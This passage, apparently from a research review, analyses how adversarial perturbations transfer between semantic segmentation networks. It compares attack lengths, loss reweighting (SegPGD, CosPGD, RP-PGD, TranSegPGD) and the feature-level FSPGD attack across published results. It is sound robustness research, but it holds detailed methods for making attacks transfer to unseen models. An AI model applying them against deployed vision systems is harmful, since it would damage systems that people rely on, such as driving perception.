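Comparing a network with and without its context module avoids most of the confounding between architectures. Arnab and colleagues did this with Dilated-Net, which has a VGG-16 "front end" with dilated convolutions and an optional context module made of further dilated convolutions. Adding the module raised the clean mIoU from 67.1 to 70.4 on Pascal VOC and from 59.0 to 62.3 on Cityscapes. These are the IoU ratios under white-box attack, in percent:

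| Dataset | Attack | Budget | Front end only | With context module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | FGSM | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Pascal VOC | Iterative, untargeted | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC | Iterative, targeted | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pascal VOC | Iterative, targeted | 2 | 41 | 33 |
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 8 | 23 | 21 |
| Cityscapes | Iterative, untargeted | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Cityscapes | Iterative, targeted | 8 | 9 | 8 |
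| Cityscapes | Iterative, targeted | 2 | 34 | 32 |

Arnab and colleagues concluded that the context module makes the network slightly less robust. Their Cityscapes results support this, but on Pascal VOC the effect depends on the attack and the budget, and at a budget of 8 it disappears or reverses. These results measure only the damage that an attack does to the network it was made for. Arnab and colleagues did not report applying the front end's perturbations to the full network, or the reverse, which would have tested the hypothesis directly.

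A search of the preprint literature found no study that trains one segmentation network at several dilation rates and measures how well adversarial examples transfer between the versions. The nearest match concerns optical flow networks, which estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) set the dilation rate in the encoder of one such network, FlowNetC, to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and attacked each version separately with adversarial patches, without testing transfer. Higher rates made the network more robust to the patches but much less accurate on clean video. At rate 8, the average error was already 18.81 pixels without an attack, and it rose to 23.4 with an optimised patch of 102 × 102 pixels and to 23.32 with a patch of plain noise. Because the optimised patch raised the error barely more than noise did, the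 apparent robustness is weak evidence about how dilation affects a network that works well.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) recommends dilated convolutions because they make segmentation networks more robust to many real-world image corruptions. These corruptions are not optimized against any network, so the finding does not extend to adversarial perturbations, let alone to their transfer between networks.

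The missing experiment on how ASPP rates affect transfer would be easy to add to existing work. *Resolution-Aware Design* compares ASPP rates on several datasets, but it measures segmentation performance, not transfer. To isolate the effect of the rates, every network would have to start from the same backbone weights. A second set of networks with separately trained backbones would show whether that effect is large enough to matter compared with the effect of the weights.

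## Experiments that lengthen the attack: overfitting to the surrogate

Unlike the experiments on scale and context, these keep the image and network fixed and change only the number of attack steps. Sometimes extra steps keep lowering the surrogate's score while the target's score recovers, which suggests that the later steps overfit to the surrogate by fitting details that only it has. Gu and colleagues found this overfitting severe in some segmentation networks and absent in another.

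### The analogy with training

The terms "underfit" and "overfit" come from training neural networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wrote that one-step FGSM "underfits" the network it attacks, while iterative FGSM can settle in a poor local maximum of the loss and "overfit" it. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, set out the analogy in full. An attack optimises the adversarial image as training optimises a network's weights. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target networks to the test data, so transfer corresponds to generalisation.

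If the analogy with overfitting holds, attacking several surrogates at once should improve transfer, as more training data improves generalization. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a relevant test on ImageNet classifiers. Ten-step PGD fooled an Inception-v3 target on 27% of images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and on 36% with DenseNet-201. Attacking both of these and a ResNet-34 together fooled it on 66%.

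Overfitting here means a decline in test results as training continues, or in transfer as the attack gets longer. A network can have a large gap between training and test results without that decline. Likewise, a perturbation can transfer poorly at every attack length. Song and colleagues use "overfit" for the gap itself, which they call feature fixation, but lengthening the attack detects only the decline.

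### Attack length on ImageNet classifiers

Gu and colleagues varied the length of their attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using mainly VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as surrogates. The budget was 0.03 and the step size 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. After two steps the targets were still fairly accurate. Their accuracy fell as the attack grew longer, but with every surrogate it rose again once the attack ran past about 20 steps. By 100 steps transfer was poor. The usual choice of 10 or 20 steps was close to the best.

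The weak start is caused by small perturbations as well as underfitting. Two steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by at most 0.02, so the shortest attacks could not use the full budget. The later decline is harder to explain by perturbation size, because attacks can use the full budget from the third step onwards.

The decline was steeper for ResNet surrogates than for VGG ones, with GoogleNet in between. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, later found a much flatter curve when they ran PGD on a ResNet-50 for 10, 20 and 40 steps and tested the resulting images on ten other classifiers, three of them transformers. The average success rates were 13.4%, 14.1% and 13.7%. They describe the 40-step result as overfitting, but it is still slightly better than the 10-step one. They also stopped well short of the 100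 steps at which Gu and colleagues found poor transfer.

### Attack length on segmentation networks

Gu and colleagues then varied the number of steps in their attacks on segmentation networks. With a PSPNet on ResNet-50 as the surrogate, transfer peaked after about 5 steps and then declined steeply. Results were similar with a PSPNet on ResNet-101 and a DeepLabv3 on ResNet-50 as surrogates. With an FCN8s on VGG-16, transfer improved with more steps and did not decline even after 10,000.

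ResNet surrogates therefore overfitted sooner in segmentation than in classification, while the VGG surrogate overfitted only in classification.

Overfitting cannot be the only reason for weak transfer. After 1,000 steps, perturbations computed on the FCN still left a PSPNet with ResNet-101 at an IoU ratio of 51%. Five steps on the DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50, which overfits quickly, reduced the same target's ratio to 28%. The resemblance between the two ResNets probably helped the DeepLabv3, but a surrogate prone to overfitting can still be the better one if the attacker stops in time.

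These runs also don't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the network, because both ResNet designs have dilated convolutions and a context module, while the VGG surrogate has neither. The backbone is the more likely cause, since VGG classifiers also overfitted less. Attacking an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone over the same range of attack lengths would separate the two effects.

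### Skip connections

Gu and colleagues attribute the steep decline on ResNets to the way these networks are built. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds the output of a few layers, the residual module $f$, to its own input:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

The path that carries $z_i$ forward unchanged is the skip connection. When the attacker computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$, each block contributes a factor with two parts. For three blocks,

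$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_3}\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

The 1 in each factor comes from the skip connection, and the derivative comes from the residual module. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path through the three blocks.

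Wu and colleagues tested which gradient paths produce transferable perturbations. They ran iterative FGSM on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a VGG-19 as the target. Skipping the last two residual modules in the gradient raised success on the target from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then multiplied every residual derivative by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, a change they call the Skip Gradient Method. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten steps of PGD, success against Inception-v3 rose from 22.8% to 36.7% for a ResNet-50 surrogate and from 26.6% to 44.8% for a ResNet-152.

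This is good evidence that gradients through residual modules transfer worse than gradients through skip connections. Gu and colleagues also argue that an attack fits the residual modules more closely as it gets longer. Wu and colleagues did not test that claim in these experiments, because they kept the attack at ten steps. Lengthening the attack at $\gamma = 1$ and at $\gamma = 0.5$ would test it. If the claim is right, transfer should decline less at $\gamma = 0.5$.

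GoogleNet overfitted slightly more than VGG, even though Gu and colleagues say it has no skip connections. Residual modules may make overfitting worse, but something else must cause it in networks that lack them.

### Gradients averaged over pixels

An attack overfits to a ResNet segmentation network after 5 steps but to a ResNet classifier only after about 20. Skip connections do not explain this difference, and Gu and colleagues attribute it to the loss. They assume that a gradient averaged over all pixels represents the surrogate more accurately than the gradient of a single classification loss, so the attack fits the surrogate faster. They do not test this assumption.

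The attack on FCN8s also averaged over pixels, yet it did not overfit in 10,000 steps, which counts against the idea that averaging causes overfitting. It also counts against the weaker idea that averaging only speeds up whatever overfitting the backbone allows. FCN8s has a VGG backbone, and attacks on VGG classifiers do overfit, so averaging should have made the attack on FCN8s overfit sooner.

Counting terms in the loss suggests the opposite, that attacks on segmentation networks should overfit less than attacks on classifiers. A segmentation loss has one term per pixel, so an attacker has only three values of a colour image to adjust for each term, whereas a classifier's 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values and one loss term. In ordinary training, more constraints per adjustable value usually mean less overfitting. The prediction matches the results for the FCN8s but not for the PSPNet.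 The comparison with training is loose, however, because all the pixel losses come from one network and, in Lin and colleagues' terms, amount to a single training example.

One could test the assumption by computing the loss on a random subset of the pixels at each step, which makes the gradient noisier. If accurate gradients cause the fast overfitting, the peak should move to a later step. Attacks that weight pixels unequally also change the average, but they were designed for other purposes.

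### One step against ten

He and colleagues ran one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD on the same networks, which shows how much the extra steps help or hurt the attack for each pair of networks. The table gives IoU ratios in percent, so lower values mean stronger transfer. The ResNet-50 network is a DeepLabv3, and the ResNet-101 and MobileNet networks are DeepLabv3+.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Target | FGSM, 1 step | PGD, 10 steps |
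|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 66 | 54 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 66 | 47 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-50 | FCN VGG-16 | 71 | 87 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-101 | FCN VGG-16 | 73 | 87 |
| Pascal VOC | FCN VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 51 | 26 |
| Pascal VOC | FCN VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | 60 | 38 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 51 | 39 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 40 | 27 |
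| Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | 39 | 55 |
| Cityscapes | ResNet-101 | MobileNet | 36 | 53 |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | 43 | 61 |
| Cityscapes | MobileNet | ResNet-101 | 53 | 71 |

Ten-step PGD and one-step FGSM each transfer better on six of the twelve pairs. PGD transfers better between the two ResNets and from the FCN to either ResNet. FGSM transfers better from ResNet to VGG-16 and on every pair that includes MobileNet.

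Overfitting would explain much of this pattern. Details that the attack fits on one ResNet may also exist in another ResNet but not in a VGG or MobileNet network. The strong results from the FCN agree with Gu and colleagues' finding that its perturbations keep improving with more steps.

FGSM's wins may instead come from its larger perturbations. On the ResNet and MobileNet surrogates, FGSM changes pixel values about three times as much as PGD, and a larger perturbation may do more damage to an unrelated network whatever its direction. PGD's wins are better evidence because it used much smaller changes. Running FGSM with a budget of about 2.6 would remove the difference in size.

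The same comparison among classifiers also gives mixed results. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, FGSM transferred better than iterative FGSM on 10 of 12 pairs. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ten-step PGD transferred better than FGSM on 9 of 12. Step size may be part of the reason. Dong and colleagues describe dividing the budget by the number of steps, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if every step moves it the same way. Wu and colleagues took steps of 2 with a budget of 16, so eight steps in the same direction were enough.

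### Comparing papers that use different step counts

Published PGD attacks on segmentation networks use 5, 10, 20 or 1,000 steps. If transfer from a ResNet surrogate peaks near 5 steps, the longer attacks continue past the point where they transfer best. The table gives results on Pascal VOC with a ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, again as IoU ratios in percent. The ResNet-101 target is a DeepLabv3, except in He and colleagues' study, where it is a DeepLabv3+.

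| Study | Steps | ResNet-101 target | FCN VGG-16 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | 28 | 38 |
| He and colleagues | 10 | 54 | 87 |
| Jia and colleagues | 20 | 42 | – |
| Park and colleagues | 20 | 68 | 78 |

The 5-step attack transfers best, as expected from Gu and colleagues' curves. But the two 20-step results against ResNet-101 differ by 26 points, more than the 14 points between Gu's and Jia's results. Step count is therefore only one of several differences between the studies, and probably not the largest.

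Gu et al. and Jia et al. may have used the same weights, so their results give the cleanest comparison of 5 steps with 20. With the DeepLabv3 surrogate, the 20-step attack transferred 14 points worse. With a PSPNet surrogate on the same backbone, both attacks left the ResNet-101 targets at 47% and 48%. This is surprising if PSPNet overfits as drastically as Gu et al. report, although the smaller step size in Jia et al. might delay the decline.

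Step count also affects the ranking of attacks. Researchers who propose a new attack usually run it and plain PGD for the same number of steps. If the new attack keeps improving after PGD has passed its peak, part of the reported advantage comes from the number of steps chosen. Gu and colleagues avoided this when they tested dynamic scaling, their random-resizing attack, which showed no decline with more steps. They ran it for 1,000 steps and ran the plain attacks for the number of steps that worked best for each.

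An attacker who cannot test on the target needs another way to choose the number of steps. Wu and colleagues describe tuning $\gamma$ on a second network that the attacker already has, then using the same value against the unknown target. In their experiments, the best value against VGG-19 was also the best against a much deeper network. The same procedure would work for the number of steps if the peak depended mainly on the surrogate, as Gu and colleagues' curves suggest.

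### Retests on newer networks

In 2025, Song and colleagues varied the length of their attack, SegTrans, from 1 to 50 steps. The surrogates were an FCN, a PSPNet and a DeepLabv1 on ResNet-50, and the target was a DeepLabv3+ on ResNet-101. The attack's performance levelled off after 5 steps and was best at 10. This is compatible with the steep decline Gu and colleagues found, because SegTrans gives the surrogate a different random selection of image patches each time it computes a gradient, and this variation may prevent overfitting, much as dynamic scaling does.

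The best length can also be far greater than 20 steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept images and text. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. Each model was tested on 100 image pairs, so the last three figures are too close to establish a decline.

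Using many surrogates may remove the peak. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), attacks that accumulate gradients over the steps need a carefully tuned length, because too many steps harm transfer. This qualifies Dong and colleagues' claim that momentum preserves transfer as the attack gets longer. The paper's own method brings in more varied surrogates as it takes more steps, and its transfer keeps improving, as the training analogy predicts.

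None of these retests runs plain PGD for increasing numbers of iterations on a transformer segmentation network. SegFormer and Mask2Former would be informative surrogates because transformers also have skip connections but use attention layers in place of most convolutions. If transfer also peaked early with these surrogates, that would support the skip-connection explanation beyond ResNets.

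## Experiments that change the attack's loss

Nearly all the attacks in the previous section raised the cross-entropy averaged over pixels. Several groups have kept the steps of PGD but changed the loss. Most of them wanted to do more damage to the network under attack, and they succeeded. Studies have reached opposite results on whether the new losses also help transfer, even for the same attack.

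### How mislabelled pixels dominate the average

At each pixel the network computes a raw score $z_c$ for every class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the correct class is $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$ with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c \quad (c \neq y)$$

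The gradient with respect to the correct class's score therefore has size $1-p_y$. This is 0.99 at a pixel where the attack has already reduced the correct class's probability to 0.01, and 0.05 at a pixel where that probability is still 0.95. The first gradient is about 20 times larger, so in an image with equal numbers of both kinds of pixel, the mislabelled ones supply 95% of the total gradient size.

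Increasing the loss on a pixel that is already mislabelled does not lower the surrogate's mIoU, because the pixel already counts as an error. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that such pixels made up most of the total loss during an attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet. The pixels that are still correct therefore change slowly. On an ordinary PSPNet, PGD lowered mIoU from 76.64 to 5.21 after 10 steps, and only to 3.37 after 100.

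### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD splits the pixels at each step into those the network still labels correctly, $P^T$, and those it mislabels, $P^F$, and weights the two sets differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0, and only the correctly labelled pixels count. In a 20-step attack, the weights on correctly and wrongly labelled pixels are 0.75 and 0.25 at step 11 and nearly equal at the end.

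This correction is milder than it looks. At the third of 20 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.05, so the two example pixels above contribute almost equally (0.0475 for the correct one and 0.0495 for the mislabelled one). By step 11, the mislabelled pixel contributes 6.6 times as much as the correct one.

Keeping $\lambda$ at 0 would remove the imbalance, and DAG does roughly that. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well than a rising schedule, because pixels that the attack no longer pushes can return to their correct labels. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also did worse. With the rising schedule, SegPGD reached a lower mIoU than PGD in the same number of steps on PSPNet and DeepLabv3.

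Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the two-way split with a continuous weight. Each pixel's loss is multiplied by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct label, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For such a vector the cosine reduces to

$$w = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2}}$$

If a single wrong class holds the rest of the probability, the weight is almost 1 at the pixel with $p_y = 0.95$ and about 0.01 at the pixel with $p_y = 0.01$. If the weight is treated as a constant in the gradient, the contributions become 0.05 and 0.01. CosPGD therefore reverses the imbalance throughout the attack.

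Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC. After 100 steps, PGD left an mIoU of 6.79, SegPGD 2.69 and CosPGD almost zero. In their example predictions, PGD and SegPGD turned most of the image into one class that was already present. The region that really belonged to that class stayed correct, which accounts for the last few points of mIoU. CosPGD changed that region too. Baselines differ between papers by as much as the attacks do. Gu and colleagues measured 2.85 for 100-step PGD on their own DeepLabv3, close to the 2.69 that Agnihotri and colleagues measured for SegPGD.

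### RP-PGD and TranSegPGD

RP-PGD takes account of each pixel's history. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, sort pixels into three regions:

- The false region $\mathcal{F}$ holds pixels that the network mislabelled in the clean image.
- The true region $\mathcal{T}$ holds pixels that it has labelled correctly at every step so far.
- The boundary region $\mathcal{B}$ holds pixels that were correct at first and that the attack has changed at least once, even if they have since recovered.

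At step $i$ of $N$, the weights are

$$\lambda_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathcal{B}} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathcal{F}} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

The loss gives the false region little weight because pixels that start out wrong rarely become correct. In a 100-step PGD attack on a PSPNet, fewer than 1% of them did. The boundary region matters much more. Adding it to an attack on the true region alone cut the PSPNet's mIoU from 2.65 to 0.65.

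RP-PGD also has a loss term for the network's features. It averages each class's features over the class's true region to get one vector, called a prototype. It then raises the cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. This term has a quarter of the total weight. It lowered mIoU to 8.74 when used alone, and from 0.61 to 0.48 when added to the region weights.

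Jia and colleagues designed TranSegPGD with transfer in mind. Its first stage weights correct and mislabelled pixels as SegPGD does. Its second stage measures how far each pixel's prediction has moved from the clean one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$D_i = \sum_c p^{adv}_i(c)\,\log\frac{p^{adv}_i(c)}{p^{clean}_i(c)}$$

Pixels whose divergence is above the image's mean get the larger weight. The idea comes from research on out-of-distribution data, which networks classify badly. On this view, predictions far from the clean ones should also be wrong for other networks.

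The two stages weight pixels in conflicting ways. With two classes, a pixel whose correct-class probability has fallen from 0.95 to 0.01 has a divergence of 2.9, while one that has fallen only from 0.95 to 0.90 has a divergence of 0.02. The second stage therefore gives more weight to pixels that are already badly misclassified, whereas SegPGD and CosPGD give them less.

An ablation on a PSPNet with ResNet-50 somewhat supports this choice. The first stage alone lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101 from 38.59 to 38.03, the second stage alone lowered it to 37.22, and both together lowered it to 36.74. Jia and colleagues describe the second stage's effect on transfer as large, but it is less than two points in IoU ratio.

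### Gains that stop at the backbone

Jia and colleagues ran PGD, SegPGD and TranSegPGD on all four of their networks. Averaging their 20-step results by type of target gives these IoU ratios, in percent:

| Attack | Surrogate itself | Other architecture, same backbone | Different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.6 | 6.1 | 42.1 |
| SegPGD | 2.1 | 3.6 | 41.2 |
| TranSegPGD | 1.7 | 3.3 | 39.3 |

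SegPGD cut the score that remained after PGD by more than half on the surrogate and by about 40% on targets with the same backbone. On targets with a different backbone, it lowered the score by less than one point more than PGD did. Correcting the pixel imbalance strengthens the white-box attack, but the imbalance accounts for very little of the gap between 5% and 42%.

This pattern also helps to interpret the transfer claims in the papers that introduced SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD. All three papers use PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 backbones for their main convolutional experiments, and the transfer tests they describe are mostly between those two networks. Zhang and colleagues state that RP-PGD transfers better than other attacks. In one of their tests, the perturbations came from an adversarially trained PSPNet and the target was a DeepLabv3 trained with the DDC-AT defence. The target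 scored 12% on Pascal VOC under RP-PGD and 16% under SegPGD. If the two networks share a backbone, we would expect an advantage of this size from the white-box results.

The transferred attack in that test, however, did more damage than a direct one. The SegPGD perturbations transferred from the PSPNet left an mIoU of 11.94, while 100-step PGD run directly on the same kind of defended DeepLabv3 left 18.07. This should not normally happen, so the direct attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

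### Conflicting results across backbones

Park and colleagues always use different backbones for the surrogate and target, and their results look quite different. The table shows their IoU ratios averaged over four surrogates. The ResNet columns cover eight pairs per dataset, each between a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 network.

| Attack | VOC: surrogate | VOC: ResNet targets | VOC: FCN VGG-16 | Cityscapes: surrogate | Cityscapes: ResNet targets |
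|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12 | 70 | 78 | 3 | 26 |
| SegPGD | 8 | 68 | 77 | 1 | 27 |
| CosPGD | 3 | 73 | 78 | 0 | 33 |
| RP-PGD | 1 | 81 | 78 | 0 | 33 |

CosPGD did more damage than PGD to every surrogate but less to the target on 15 of the 16 ResNet pairs. RP-PGD did less damage to the target than PGD on all 16. With a PSPNet on ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RP-PGD cut the surrogate's mIoU to 0.38 but left a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101 at 69.96, compared with 59.41 for PGD. Results with the FCN hardly differed among the four attacks.

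Other studies report conflicting results for the same attacks. The next table gives the average change in the target's IoU ratio relative to PGD, in points, so a negative number means better transfer. The Jia et al. and Park et al. rows include only pairs of ResNets with different depths.

| Study | Steps | Dataset | SegPGD | TranSegPGD | CosPGD | RP-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 20 | VOC | −1 | −3 | – | – |
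| Park and colleagues | 20 | VOC | −2 | – | +4 | +11 |
| Park and colleagues | 20 | Cityscapes | +1 | – | +7 | +7 |
| Song and colleagues | 10 | both | −2 | −4 | −4 | – |
| He and colleagues | 10 | both | +12 | – | – | – |

The study by He and colleagues is the outlier for SegPGD, which transferred worse than PGD on all 12 pairs, by 5 to 18 points. Step count cannot explain this, because Song and colleagues also used 10 steps and found a small gain. A difference in implementation is more likely. In the results of He and colleagues, SegPGD was also weaker than PGD on all six surrogates, the opposite of what the other studies found, and its perturbations were slightly smaller. He and colleagues attribute SegPGD's lack of progress after 10 steps to gradients that fall nearly to zero. Under the published schedule, the mislabelled pixels have almost half the weight by the end, so the gradients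 should not vanish, but they could if the code kept the weight of those pixels near zero. Whatever the cause, this row is poor evidence about SegPGD.

The conflicting results for CosPGD are harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues found that it transferred better than PGD on 10 of 12 pairs. One of those pairs nearly matches one that Park and colleagues tested. Both use a PSPNet on ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a DeepLab network on ResNet-101 as the target (DeepLabv3+ in one study, DeepLabv3 in the other). CosPGD did better than PGD in the first study (45% against 48%, where lower is better for the attack) and worse in the second (78% against 72%).

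Attack length could explain this reversal. CosPGD damages the surrogate faster than PGD, so its transfer might also peak sooner, between 10 and 20 steps. But the studies also used different weights, and PGD gave 48% in one and 72% in the other. Running both attacks at 5, 10 and 20 steps on one set of networks would show whether attack length causes the reversal.

An attack can gain white-box strength without losing transfer, although Jia and colleagues write that there is always a trade-off between the two. PGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD do show this trade-off in the results of Park and colleagues, but SegPGD and TranSegPGD improved both measures a little in the four-network comparison. NI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the plain attack and computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, matched PGD's 12% on the Pascal VOC surrogates and reduced the ResNet targets to 44%, compared with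 70% for PGD.

The trade-off among the reweighted attacks likely arises because pushing a pixel that the surrogate already mislabels no longer helps against the surrogate but can still help against the target. The two networks' class boundaries differ slightly, so a pixel that has just crossed the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. CosPGD stops pushing such pixels almost at once. This would also explain why TranSegPGD gains a little from its second stage, which does the reverse. None of these studies tested the explanation directly. A test could record the margin by which the surrogate mislabels each pixel and check whether the target is more likely to mislabel the pixels with the largest margins.

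### FSPGD: attacking features in the middle of the network

Park and colleagues dropped the output loss. Their attack, FSPGD, uses the features at one layer inside the surrogate's backbone, where each of $N$ positions has a vector. It compares the clean image's vectors $f_x(i)$ with the attacked image's vectors $f_a(i)$ and does not use the true labels.

The external loss measures how far each position has moved from its clean features:

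$$L_{ex} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_x(i), f_a(i)\big)$$

Raising this loss turns the attacked features away from the clean ones. It equals −1 when the features are unchanged and 0 when every feature vector is at right angles to its clean version.

The internal loss concerns pairs of positions. In the clean image, the features of one car closely resemble those of another car elsewhere in the street. Park and colleagues show that this resemblance survives PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. They argue that these attacks then repeat one pattern over all objects of a class, and that a less varied perturbation is less likely to work on another network. FSPGD selects the pairs whose clean features have a cosine similarity above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees, and lowers their similarity in the attacked image:

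$$L_{in} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p,q} M_B(p,q)\,\cos\big(f_a(p), f_a(q)\big)$$

The mask $M_B$ is 1 for the selected pairs and 0 for all others, and $K$ is the number of selected pairs. The attack raises a mixture that changes with the step $t$, counted from 0:

$$L = \lambda_t L_{ex} + (1-\lambda_t) L_{in}, \qquad \lambda_t = t/T$$

A 20-step attack therefore begins with the internal loss alone and ends with 95% of the weight on the external loss.

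The ablation of the two terms only partly supports the argument about repeated patterns. Used alone, the external loss worked well and the internal loss worked badly. A fixed equal mixture of the two was no better than the external loss alone, and only the changing schedule was clearly better.

There may be a simpler reason why the schedule helps. The cosine similarity between two identical vectors is at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. At the start of the attack, the features differ from the clean ones only because of the random starting noise, so the gradient of the external loss mostly follows that noise. The internal loss has a useful gradient from the first step, because the features of two cars are similar but not identical. It could therefore be giving the attack a better start, even if similarity between objects has little to do with transfer. Replacing the internal loss with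 ordinary cross-entropy for the first few steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

Park and colleagues also tried layers throughout the encoder, and transfer was best from the middle ones. They suggest that early layers capture only simple textures and that late layers overfit to the surrogate's outputs. For ResNet-50 they chose the second block of a stage they call Conv3_x, and for ResNet-101 the tenth block of the same stage. That stage has only four blocks in the standard ResNet-101, so the tenth block probably belongs to the next stage, which has 23.

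### Results of FSPGD on convolutional targets

FSPGD transferred far better than the other attacks, using the same budget, step size and 20 steps. The IoU ratios below are percentages averaged over the same pairs as before.

| Attack | VOC: surrogate | VOC: ResNet targets | VOC: FCN VGG-16 | Cityscapes: surrogate | Cityscapes: ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12 | 70 | 78 | 3 | 26 |
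| NI-FGSM | 12 | 44 | 58 | 3 | 22 |
| FSPGD | 4 | 20 | 34 | 2 | 7 |

On some Cityscapes model pairs, FSPGD was almost as effective on the target as on the surrogate. Perturbations it made on a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101 left that surrogate at 3% and a PSPNet with ResNet-50 at 4%. CosPGD and RP-PGD brought the same surrogate to nearly 0% but left the PSPNet at 29% and 28%, respectively. FSPGD's lead was smaller on the transformer networks SegFormer and Mask2Former.

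The comparison favours FSPGD because Park and colleagues chose its layers by their average transfer, which an attacker could only estimate on a spare network. The advantage might be small, since middle layers did best in both kinds of backbone they tested.

Perturbation size is a larger concern. In He and colleagues' experiments with a DeepLabv3 surrogate, NI-FGSM's typical change was about 5.8, more than twice PGD's at the same budget. Larger perturbations may explain much of NI-FGSM's advantage over PGD and some of FSPGD's. Comparing attacks at equal typical change would show how much of the advantage is due to the loss.

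FSPGD has a smaller and less consistent advantage on adversarially trained targets. With a PSPNet on ResNet-101 as the surrogate, it left a PSPNet on ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training at 82%, compared with 94% for PGD. On a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 and the same training, FSPGD did worse than PGD, leaving 96% instead of 89%. Small differences in these results are unreliable because the PGD and RP-PGD rows for this surrogate are identical in all eight columns, apparently a copying error.

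### Overfitting and the output loss

FSPGD finds perturbations within the usual budget that transfer from one ResNet to another in 20 steps, so PGD's weak transfer is not a fixed property of the networks. Much of it comes from the attack's objective, though attacks using ordinary cross-entropy can also transfer much better with different update steps, as in NI-FGSM.

This fits the idea that output losses lead an attack to exploit details of the surrogate. PGD and SegPGD perturbations transfer well between networks that share a backbone, so those details are probably in the backbone's weights and not in the final layers. Later stages may depend more on the particular training run than middle stages do, which would explain why FSPGD works best at the middle stages.

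Zhang and colleagues credit RP-PGD's feature term with improving transfer, but Park and colleagues found that RP-PGD transferred worst of all the reweighted attacks. RP-PGD keeps three quarters of its weight on the output loss, and its feature term depends on which pixels the surrogate still labels correctly. Attacking features therefore does not help by itself, and the choice of layer and the weight on the output loss seem to matter too.

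*A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2026) creates adversarial images without using a segmentation network. Its method estimates the gradient of the distribution of natural images and moves each image towards regions where such images are rare. TranSegPGD's second stage uses similar reasoning but applies it to the surrogate's predictions instead of the image. The resulting images transfer to segmentation networks, which suggests that some weaknesses do not depend on any one network's output loss.

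These results do not test overfitting in the strict sense, because Park and colleagues compared the attacks at only one step count. A poor result for CosPGD at 20 steps could mean that it transferred better at 5 steps and then declined, or that it never transferred well. Stopping early would help only in the first case. Recording the target's mIoU after every step for PGD, CosPGD and FSPGD would distinguish the two. If output losses cause the decline, mIoU should start rising first under CosPGD, and last or not at all under FSPGD.

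## Experiments that transform the image while the attack is computed

The reweighted attacks and FSPGD changed the loss but did not transform the image. Other attacks keep the per-pixel loss and instead resize, blur, recolour or mask the image while computing the perturbation. The altered copies do little to reinforce a pattern that works only on one exact arrangement of pixels, so the attack mostly builds up patterns that still work after the changes. If these perturbations transfer better, the plain attack transferred poorly partly because it depended on exact pixels.

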